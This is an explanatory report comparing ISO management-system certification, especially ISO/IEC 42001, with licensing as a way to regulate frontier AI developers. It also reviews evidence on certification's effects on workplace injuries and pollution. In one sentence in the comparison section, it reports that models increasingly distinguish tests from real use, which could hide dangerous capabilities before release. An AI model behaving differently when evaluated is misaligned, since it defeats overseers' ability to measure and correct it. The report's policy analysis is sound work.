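# AI safety requirements: management-system standards or separate licensing

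## Management systems, certificates and licences: what the terms mean

AI safety requirements are rules about what a developer of artificial intelligence must do to keep its systems from causing serious harm, such as testing them, guarding them against theft and reporting accidents. These rules can be set out in a management-system standard, which describes how an organisation should make policy, assign responsibility, handle risk, check itself and improve. The best known are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. Companies mostly adopt these standards by choice, and many pay an outside auditor for a certificate confirming that they follow them. A government can instead require a licence, which is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. An AI developer, for example, could need the authority's approval before training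 or releasing a model.

The debate is mainly about a few frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each law defines the term differently. The severe risks in question include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers all of these and had advisers from more than 30 countries. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In the same year, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it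 then does. Most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026.

### The plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It published the sixth edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, according to the certification company DNV. The final draft of that edition, *Quality management systems* (2026), describes a repeating cycle of four steps. An organisation plans by setting objectives, finding the resources and working out what could go wrong. It then carries out the plan, checks the results against its policies, objectives and any applicable requirements, and acts on what it found.

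Clauses 1 to 3 of the standard cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Suppose a bakery that supplies bread to forty cafés wants to meet ISO 9001. Clause 4 (context) requires the owner to identify what affects the business and who has a stake in it: cafés that open at seven, the food inspector, and neighbours disturbed by vans at four in the morning. Clause 5 (leadership) requires her to sign a quality policy and decide who is responsible for what. Clause 6 (planning) covers risks, such as the oven failing, and targets, such as having no more than one delivery in a hundred late or wrong. Clause 7 (support) covers what the work needs, such as trained bakers, an accurate thermometer and records. Clause 8 (operation) covers the daily work, from taking orders to making sure burnt loaves are not delivered.

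Under clause 9 (performance evaluation), the owner counts the late deliveries, arranges an internal audit and reviews the results with her managers. Suppose four in a hundred deliveries were late. Each late delivery is a nonconformity, ISO's word for any failure to meet a requirement, and clause 10 (improvement) calls for corrective action, which means removing the cause so that the failure does not recur. An apology to the café would not be enough; the bakery might need a second oven. Roughly, clauses 4 to 6 cover planning, 7 and 8 doing, 9 checking and 10 acting.

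ISO gives the committees that write its management-system standards a common template, so ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, has the same seven headings in the same order as the others. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), the ballot draft of one revision of the template, has the placeholder "XXX" in the shared sentences, which each committee replaces with its own subject, such as "quality", "food safety" or "IT security". The common structure lets a company run one system for several standards at once. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, also follows the template, and Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, tells privacy professionals who know ISO/IEC 27001 that they will find the AI standard familiar.

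The 2023 ballot was held to add a sentence on climate to every standard in the family: "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue." This requirement is typical of management-system standards. A company has to decide whether climate change is relevant to it, but does not have to reduce its emissions.

That restraint is deliberate, because the rules that ISO/IEC (2021) set for their committees forbid management-system standards to contain product specifications, test methods or performance levels. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner in electrical and information technology.) So no clause of ISO 9001 limits the salt in the bread, and the owner chose the target of one late delivery in a hundred. The bakery still has to show that it can consistently meet the law and its customers' orders. If either sets a limit on salt, the system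 should keep the bread under it; otherwise there is no limit to meet. In a handbook for small firms on the previous edition of ISO 9001, ISO (2016) warned that a quality management system on its own will not necessarily improve a company's products.

People who are neither customers nor regulators have a weaker position in the scheme. A bakery's neighbours count as "interested parties", and the owner must find out what they require of her, but she decides which of their requirements the system will address. This hardly matters for bread, but it matters more for AI, because most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would be people who never bought anything from the developer.

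### Who vouches for whom, and who pays

ISO writes standards but does not check whether companies comply with them. Its website states that it issues no certificates and that no company can be "certified by ISO". Separate organisations called certification bodies, most of them private firms, do the certifying. A certification body audits a company and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, which is a written statement that the company meets the standard. Accreditation, often confused with certification, is confirmation by an accreditation body that a certification body is competent to certify.

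The UK government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a private non-profit company, as the country's only accreditation body. As part of its work, UKAS sends assessors on real audits to observe how a certification body's staff conduct them. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate UKAS in turn, under a common framework provided by a worldwide association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

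The company pays the certification body, which in turn pays the accreditation body. UKAS's *Accreditation costs* puts the cost for a certification body with offices abroad, at 2026–27 prices, at about £35,000 for the first assessment and £24,000 to £26,000 a year after that. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), which sets out rules for certification bodies, allows the client's payment but describes it as "a potential threat to impartiality". A certification body must document such threats and how it reduces them. It must also turn a client away if their relationship makes the threat unacceptable, for instance when a wholly owned subsidiary asks its parent for a certificate.

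IAS's *Section 9* (2021), an American accreditation body's summary of the rules, sets out a three-year timetable. The certification body begins with a two-stage audit, returns for a lighter surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and audits for renewal in the third. Some certification bodies have issued one-year certificates to make sure the client pays for the next visit. European Accreditation stated in *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) that this does not conform to the rules.

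Auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and several minor ones on the same point can together count as major. An audit only samples the system, and ISO/IEC note that it cannot guarantee full conformity. They leave responsibility for results with the client. Outsiders learn less than the auditor, because a certification body must disclose whether a certificate is valid but keep the client's confidential information private.

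None of this is compulsory in itself. UKAS says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is "not a regulator" and has no legal powers of enforcement, and that in many sectors a certification body can lawfully work without accreditation. The pressure is commercial, because a supplier whose certificate comes from an unaccredited body may be shut out of large contracts.

### What a licence adds

A licence depends on four powers of a public authority. The authority can forbid the activity to anyone without permission, attach conditions to the permission, inspect both before the activity starts and while it continues, and withdraw the permission, after which continuing the activity is unlawful.

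A certification body has powers similar to most of those a licensing authority has. It can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and it visits the company every year. But it can't prohibit a company from operating without a certificate. A bakery that loses its ISO 9001 certificate can keep baking. It can also look for another auditor, and ISO advises companies to evaluate several before choosing one. A company can't choose its licensing authority unless it moves abroad.

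Because licensing prohibits an activity until the regulator approves it, a company must wait for the decision, whereas a company seeking a certificate can operate in the meantime. This is a large part of why people who fear an irreversible accident favour licensing and people who fear a slow or timid regulator oppose it. Companies sometimes wait for a government's consent even though no law requires them to, which is known as de facto licensing.

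"Licensing AI" can mean at least four things, depending on what needs the permission:

- A company. The authority asks whether the organisation is fit to do this kind of work at all. It looks at people, procedures and security, much as a management-system auditor would.
- A model. The authority decides about one product and needs tests of that product. A new version may need a new decision.
- A training run, the long computation that produces a model. The decision comes before the model exists, so nobody can test it yet. The authority has to go by the developer's plans, the amount of computing power and the behaviour of earlier models.
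- A use. The model itself needs no permission, but putting it to work in a particular setting does. A hospital might need a licence to let a model diagnose patients and none to let it draft letters.

A licence for a company does little about a dangerous model from a well-run firm, and a licence to release a model comes too late if the model is stolen or causes harm inside the company before release.

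Several instruments fall between a certificate and a licence in strength. Registration requires a company to enter itself or its model on an official list. Notification requires it to tell the authority something, such as that a training run has begun, but it may then proceed, sometimes after a waiting period. A mandatory audit requires it to let an outside body examine it, and perhaps publish the findings, but a bad report does not by itself stop the company from proceeding. These labels are not a reliable guide to strength, since registration amounts to a licence if officials can refuse it and the activity is unlawful without it.

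### Why the choice is not strictly either-or

Legislators can oblige companies to run a management system, and a licensing authority can make one a condition of the licence. ISO anticipates such uses by requiring anyone who proposes a new management-system standard to state whether it will serve as guidance, a contractual specification or a regulatory one. In some industries certification is already a legal requirement, so a company cannot ignore the loss of its certificate. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with UKAS, the government will specify the use of UKAS-accredited bodies where British legislation calls for certification or testing that accreditation covers. ISO/IEC expressly allow a certification body to be part of a government and to have regulatory authority of its own.

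How demanding a requirement is and how hard it is to escape are separate matters, and a mixed scheme includes only what its designers put into it. Suppose a licence for frontier developers had a single condition, a certified management system. The authority could shut a company down, but it would have no measure of its own for whether a given model was too dangerous to release. Conversely, a developer could publicly promise to meet a very strict limit on its models' capabilities, with nobody able to enforce the promise.

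### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Names like "certificate", "registration" and "licence" cover such different arrangements that asking the same five questions about each scheme is a safer way to compare them. Here are the answers for an ISO 9001 certificate and a driving licence.

| Question | ISO 9001 certificate | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the check cover? | A sample of how the company works | One person's knowledge and driving |
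| Against what criterion? | The clauses of the standard, the law, customers' requirements and the company's own targets | A pass mark from the state |
| Who checks? | A certification body that the company chooses and pays | An examiner who acts for the state |
| When? | In a two-stage audit at the start, then every year | Before the person drives alone, and seldom afterwards |
| What follows from failure? | No certificate, but the company may go on trading | The person may not lawfully drive alone |

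A driving licence is not the stronger check in every respect. The state tests a driver once and may not test her again for decades, while a certification body returns within a year. Timing is difficult for AI because a check before release can miss dangers that appear only in use, while a later check may come after copies of the model have left the developer's control.

AI has a wider range of possible checkers than bread or driving. The checker may be the developer's own staff, a certification body, a government institute or an independent evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices. These differ in what they know, how much access they get and who pays them. Testing has also become harder for all of them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed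 before release.

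## ISO/IEC 42001: AI requirements in the family of quality and security standards

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Several of the largest AI companies are certified to it. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy research institute CEPA, names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM.

### From scope to management review

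Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers use the ranking to decide whom to interview. To meet the standard, the company first identifies its own role and those of others. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists the six roles the standard recognises: AI provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authority. The company is a producer because it develops the software and a provider because it supplies it. The employers are its customers. The applicants are AI subjects, people the system affects whether or not they chose to deal with it.

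The company then writes down the scope of its management system, which can cover the whole business or a single product. If the scope includes the ranking software but not an experimental chatbot, the certificate will not apply to the chatbot and the auditor has no reason to look at it.

Top management issues an AI policy, a short document that states the company's aims for its AI and commits the company to meeting the requirements that apply. Managers also assign responsibilities, so that a particular person is accountable when the rankings go wrong.

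A company begins its AI risk assessment by writing its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each event would be, and compares the estimates with the criteria. With hiring software, one obvious risk is that it has learned from past hiring decisions and ranks women lower for engineering jobs. The company might decide to tolerate a gap of up to three percentage points between men's and women's chances of an interview, while a competitor might choose a limit of one point or ten.

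A risk assessment can easily become a list of dangers to the company, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The standard therefore also requires an assessment of the AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society. The company must consider, for example, the applicant who never gets an interview and never learns why. ISO/IEC 27001 has no equivalent step because it deals with protecting information. The impact assessment also requires the company to consider outsiders more explicitly than the bakery must consider its neighbours under ISO 9001, although the company still judges how much weight their interests deserve.

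Next, the company decides what to do about each risk and compares its measures with the list of controls in the standard's Annex A. A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as a test before each release. The company then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls that apply and those that do not, with a reason for each exclusion. This statement is the document that a certification audit works through, according to Fabio Rovai's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a study by the small consultancy Tesseract Academy of what buyers can find out about certificates.

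The company then carries out the plan and repeats its risk and impact assessments at set intervals and after major changes. It also runs internal audits. Employees can do these, but they must be impartial, so the engineer who built the ranking model should not audit it. An audit might find that nobody has repeated the bias test since the last update. In the management review, the company's leaders go through the audit findings, measurements and failures and decide what to change.

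### What an auditor asks to see

Annex A has 38 controls under nine objectives. The objectives cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of an AI system, data, information for people outside the company, use of AI, and dealings with suppliers and customers. As Dhiman explains, Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls and Annex C lists AI-specific sources of risk. One is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as real-world conditions grow less like its training data.

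One control requires a process for recording the provenance of data, meaning where the data came from and what has happened to it since. An auditor at the recruitment company would start by asking for the written process. She might then pick one dataset, say 200,000 old job applications, and ask who supplied it, on what terms, and who removed the names. If nobody can answer, the company is not following its process, and she records a nonconformity.

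Another control, on verification and validation, requires the company to define how it tests a system and by what criteria. The auditor asks for the test plan, the results for the version now on sale and the record of who approved its release. If the company set a limit of three points for the gap between men and women and the test found six, she will ask why the software went on sale. But she will not rerun the test herself, and she has no limit of her own to replace the company's.

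The company also needs a way for people to report concerns about its AI. Documents are weak evidence that this works, so a good auditor talks to staff. She might ask a junior engineer how he would report a concern about the model and what happened the last time somebody did.

A company can leave out a control if it can justify doing so. For example, a firm that only uses other companies' AI may have little need for controls on training data. Google Cloud writes in its customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. The certificate does not list the exclusions, as Rovai points out, so a buyer has to ask for the Statement of Applicability to see them.

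### Adding AI to an existing security system

A company that already meets ISO/IEC 27001 can extend much of its management system to AI, including its internal audits, management reviews, controlled records, and the Statement of Applicability for its security controls. It still has to add the impact assessment and most of the AI controls.

TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK, a logistics company, used its existing management systems as a starting point for ISO/IEC 42001 after building Sidekick, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *TVS Sidekick* that these systems covered information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. The company compared what they did with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and found that its data management and cybersecurity work under ISO/IEC 27001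 carried over. The areas left to concentrate on were AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continual improvement, not leadership, roles, objectives or training.

The company had a method for scoring AI risks by likelihood and impact, and its main difficulty was keeping up with new risks. Its AI team began collecting research reviews and case studies in a database that all employees can open directly or query through Sidekick. The team monitors the number of messages and users, the average response time and the number of messages per session, and breaks usage down by department, job title and individual. To make improvements, it plans to regularly interview the groups of employees who could benefit most from the assistant.

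Those usage figures are a good measure of whether employees use Sidekick, but they are poor evidence that its answers are right. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe them as a starting point for measures of performance and safety, and the company was still building its system at the time. Still, usage is much easier to count than errors, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide what it needs to measure.

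The company adopted ISO/IEC 42001 partly to prepare for the EU AI Act. The standard does not by itself give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, and the European standards bodies have written a separate standard, EN 18286, for that purpose.

### The audit cycle and the rules for auditors

Certification follows the same three-year timetable as ISO 9001, with a two-stage audit and then yearly surveillance. *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), a guide on a personal website, describes the process for the AI standard. In stage 1 the auditors judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2 they work mainly from the Statement of Applicability but also examine internal audit reports and impact assessments. A panel that took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

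According to the same guide, auditors on surveillance visits always check performance evaluation, improvement and any changes, and they pay special attention to AI systems the company has added since stage 2. An AI incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit. Yearly visits suit a company whose products change slowly better than a frontier developer, which may release several models between visits. Without an extra audit, the auditor may not examine how the developer handled a release until months after the model became public.

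The guide describes auditors who know both AI and management systems as scarce between 2024 and 2026. ISO and IEC addressed auditors' competence in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It adds AI requirements for certification bodies to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) says auditors need specialised knowledge of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency in AI, and clear rules for conducting assessments. Accreditation bodies can use the document as a criterion when they assess a certifier, according to the scope text in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

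Companies could therefore buy certificates for about 19 months before any rules specific to AI certifiers existed. According to Rovai, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, first accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. The certifier was Schellman, which later certified Anthropic, AWS and IBM. Accreditation bodies then had only older, more general requirements to follow. Rovai thinks the early certificates still have value but rest on a different kind of assurance from those issued today, and buyers who don't know the dates can't tell the two apart.

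### How many certificates there are

The annual ISO Survey is the usual source for the number of management-system certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary of the 2024 figures, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard.

The survey shows that the older standards are common, with 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 in 2024. The United States, where most of the best-known frontier developers are based, has only about 2% of the ISO 9001 certificates and 4% of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

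However, the survey does not reliably measure growth. Much of the reported increase between 2023 and 2024, 76% for ISO 9001 certificates and 104% for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, is probably due to a change in counting. Earlier editions relied on numbers from certification bodies, not all of which reported every year. The 2024 numbers come from IAF CertSearch, an online database of certificates.

Outsiders would struggle to do their own count for ISO/IEC 42001. Rovai found that CertSearch does not let users list certificates by certification body. He also searched the public register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, and found no mention of the standard, although the certifier BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for it nine months earlier.

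### What the developers' certificates cover

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to have one. The announcement refers to the company's "AI management system" and lists no products. A help page for Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's credentials and refers users of the consumer versions of Claude to a different page. The company offers the certificate itself through its online Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard in general terms but does not state the certificate's scope.

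OpenAI describes the widest scope. According to its *Security & privacy*, its AI management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models, in its roles as AI producer and AI provider. OpenAI uses the word "certifications" for its security and privacy standards but not in its sentence on ISO/IEC 42001. However, it displays an ISO 42001 badge, and Bologa counts it among the certified companies. The table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows customers which security and privacy audits cover each product, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Codex, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

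Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certification in December 2024 in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Microsoft's certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. AWS's covers some of its services, according to an AWS post preserved in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AWS achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System accredited certification*. IBM's covers its Granite language models.

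These scopes mostly cover things customers can buy. That makes sense for a credential that companies use to win contracts, but some of the severe risks arise earlier, when a developer trains a model or uses it internally before release. Of the developers' descriptions, OpenAI's comes closest to including that stage, because it mentions models and the role of producer. Microsoft's certificate raises a different problem, because a business that rents an OpenAI model through Azure may take the ISO/IEC 42001 badge as a judgement on the model, when the audit examined how Microsoft manages its service.

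### A certificate for a process

The main limit of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a certificate is evidence that a company has a process for handling AI risks, not that its models are safe, because the company sets its own risk criteria. Dhiman's legal analysis likewise finds that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves it to context, contracts or the law to define which risks are high or unacceptable. Bologa notes that the certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

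EY CertifyPoint (2026), which certifies Google Cloud's quality management under ISO 9001, states that its certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, citing the limits of sampling. This reservation would apply at least as strongly to an AI audit, since the behaviour of a large model is harder to sample than the handling of customer complaints.

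OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides models into tiers of risk. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI writes that ISO 42001 was among the standards that informed its approach, but it defined the tiers itself. Another developer could decide that help for novices is an acceptable risk and add safeguards only at something like the third tier. Both companies could pass an ISO 42001 audit if they documented and followed their own criteria. An auditor can object if a developer has no criteria or ignores the ones it has, but the standard sets no threshold for rejecting lenient ones.

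Defenders of the standard can accept all this and still value the certificate. KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, argues that the standard turns principles of responsible AI into defined accountability, controls and evidence. For example, a company that had only claimed on its website to take bias seriously should, after an audit, have a person responsible for bias, a test for it, and a record of the results. If the software harms someone, investigators can see what the company knew and who decided to go ahead.

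ISO/IEC 42001 also provides a common vocabulary. A hospital in Spain and a software company in Canada can use the same terms for roles, risks and controls, and write them into a contract. The US standards agency NIST publishes a table that links its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001, so that companies can move between the two. Rovai found that none of the table's 281 references points to a control in Annex A, and that the table is based on the standard's final draft, not the published edition. These gaps make the table less useful, but most of the references point to the guidance in Annex B, whose numbering matches Annex A, so a reader can usually find the corresponding control.

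The added cost can be low for a company that already has other management systems, since it can reuse much of them, as TVS Supply Chain Solutions did. IBM reports that its certification took under three months and that the auditors found no nonconformities. IBM attributes this to mature governance, which may well be right, but a standard that required little of such a company would produce the same result, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without the audit report. Bologa expects large companies to absorb the expense of meeting both the ISO standard and the European one, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

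The defenders' best argument is probably international reach. The EU has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk AI to 2027 and 2028. Elsewhere, according to Bologa, the United States relies on existing laws and voluntary guidance, Britain on sector regulators, and Singapore on voluntary testing. A certificate means the same thing in all these places. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told Bologa that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act struggle to keep pace" with the technology, whereas standards gave his company a structure for managing risk.

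These are good reasons for a corporate customer to prefer a certified supplier. Certification does less for people who might be harmed by a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model helped to cause, because their safety depends on the limit the developer set on acceptable risk. A law could set that limit instead, and the auditor could then ask for evidence that the developer stays within it. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for a defence in court. According to Dhiman, the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

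## What certification has done for quality, workplace safety and pollution control

Companies have held certificates for quality, workplace safety and environmental management since the 1990s, so researchers can check whether the certified ones behave better. Much of the research concerns what certified companies gain. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance*, for example, reviews studies of sales, profits, wages and exports. Other studies measure injuries and pollution, and these are more useful for judging whether certification is a good way to make an industry safer.

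### Safer companies, or companies made safer

Certified companies might have fewer accidents because careful companies are more likely to apply for a certificate (a selection effect), because the work of earning and keeping it prevents accidents, or both.

Suppose one group of warehouses gets a safety certificate and a similar group does not. Before certification, the first group had 40 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and the second had 50. Three years later the figures are 30 and 45. The difference between the groups is now 15, but it was already 10 before certification, so a seller who truthfully said that certified warehouses have a third fewer injuries would exaggerate the effect of certification. The uncertified group's rate also fell by 5, perhaps because everybody bought better forklifts, so certification can account for at most 5 of the certified group's drop of 10.

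This calculation is called difference-in-differences. Researchers usually combine it with matching, comparing each certified company with uncertified ones of a similar size, industry and record. The result can still be wrong if something else changes at the same time. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace the forklifts, and researchers would then attribute the effect of the new forklifts to the certificate.

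A customer looking for a safe supplier has little reason to care whether certification made warehouses safer or they were safer already, because certified warehouses are the better ones in both cases. The difference matters to a legislator, because if the law makes certification compulsory, careless warehouses will have certificates too, and the law's only benefit will be the 5 injuries that certification prevented.

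### Injuries at certified workplaces

The largest American study found both effects. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard on which ISO based its current one, ISO 45001. According to the podcast episode *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, ten certification bodies gave them the names, addresses and certification dates of the American workplaces they had certified, just over 1,300 certifications. The researchers linked these to a mandatory federal injury survey sent to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year.

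Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek the certificate. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard. Bureau Veritas sells certification, but this figure does not favour its product. After matching, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification itself reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker moved to another job or to restricted duties by 24%. The 24% fall suggests that certified employers were not reducing their recorded days lost by giving more injured workers desk jobs, since that should have increased such cases.

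Danish data are less favourable. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower than the others' two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after it, so the gap barely changed. The researchers found no decrease in reportable accidents overall.

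Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may choose to certify, or workplaces may improve while they prepare for the first audit. If the second is right, the standard did some good, but the later years of surveillance audits added little measurable benefit. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest further improvement.

Canada has its own safety certificate, the Certificate of Recognition (COR). Certified firms in British Columbia and Alberta reduced their rate of lost-time injuries, those that keep a worker off the job, by 12 to 14% more than uncertified firms, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). In Ontario the overall effect looks larger but depends heavily on the kind of firm. Macpherson and McLeod (2026, *Journal of Safety Research*) compared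 346 certified firms there with 310 matched uncertified ones from 2009 to 2020. Lost-time injuries fell by 28% more at the certified firms and high-impact injuries by 20% more, but injuries that caused no lost working time did not fall any faster than at uncertified firms.

The benefit in Ontario was largest in construction, in bigger firms and in recently certified firms. Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in small firms or outside construction. They warn that, even in construction, part of the result may be due to unmeasured differences between firms that chose certification and those that did not. The 28% figure is therefore poor evidence for extending the scheme to other industries, such as restaurants.

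*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) followed 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a frontier developer's operations are complex.

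A quality certificate does less for safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster than non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about meeting customers' requirements, and most of these results are what one would expect from a company with satisfied customers.

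Government inspectors can avoid the selection problem by choosing workplaces at random. According to a U.S. Department of Labor review, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms in California with 409 similar firms from 1996 to 2006. Injury rates fell by about 9% more at the inspected firms. This is less than the 20% for OHSAS 18001, but easier to believe because the inspected firms had not volunteered.

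### Pollution, and certificates without the practice

Workplace injuries happen to a company's own staff, and the company pays for many of them through absences and insurance. Pollution mostly harms people outside the company, so it is a closer parallel to the misuse of AI.

The main certificate here is ISO 14001, for environmental management. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared emissions at more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than the others, even though the certificate's monitoring and sanctions are weak. In a second 2005 article, on nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act, they found that certified facilities obeyed the law better than they would have without the certificate. This analysis accounted for each facility's earlier record and for the fact that facilities had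 chosen to join.

Other studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results. One likely reason is that some companies get the certificate for its reputation and then do little of what it requires. Aravind and Christmann (2011) therefore looked at how well certified facilities had implemented the standard. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that they found no significant difference in environmental performance between poor implementers and uncertified facilities. An ISO certificate carries no grade, so outsiders cannot tell good implementers from poor ones. Canadian safety audits do produce a score, and the Institute for Work & Health notes that injury rates differ between high- and low-scoring certified firms.

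Auditors are supposed to catch companies that hold a certificate but don't follow the standard. Whether they do depends partly on what happens to auditors who report problems at a company that is paying them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution from the chimney and waste pipe, and reported the readings to the regulator.

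The scheme's formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and plants that filed no report could lose their water and electricity. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

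The sample was 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
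- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest got 40,000 or 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the audit readings wrongly showed compliance.

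Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that could not dismiss it, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new rules putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

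About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme half a per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

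Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases for plants less than one and a half times over.

Assignment by lottery, the flat fee and the rechecks all started together at the same plants, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubt that any would have worked alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee and no rechecks can keep the money without auditing more carefully. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, even with rechecks. An auditor assigned by lottery will skip measurements if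 the fee does not cover them.
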